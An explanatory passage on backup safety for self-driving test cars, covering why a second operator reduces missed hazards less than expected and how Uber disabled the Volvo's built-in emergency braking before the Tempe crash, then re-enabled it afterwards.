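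Adding a second operator is unlikely to reduce missed hazards as much as multiplying the two people's miss rates suggests. If each person independently misses 10% of hazards, 1% are missed by both. If half of each person's misses are hazards that neither can see, about 5% are missed by both. The second operator also needs time to warn the driver, and each may rely on the other to watch.

### Backup from the car itself

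The Volvo in Tempe had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off in automated mode. The companies feared that the two sets of radars would interfere and that the brakes would receive conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with these functions active, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the operator did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it.

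After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it kept Volvo's functions on when it resumed testing. Such a backup reduces the number of failures that need a human response, and its warning can alert the driver to some failures that would otherwise be silent.
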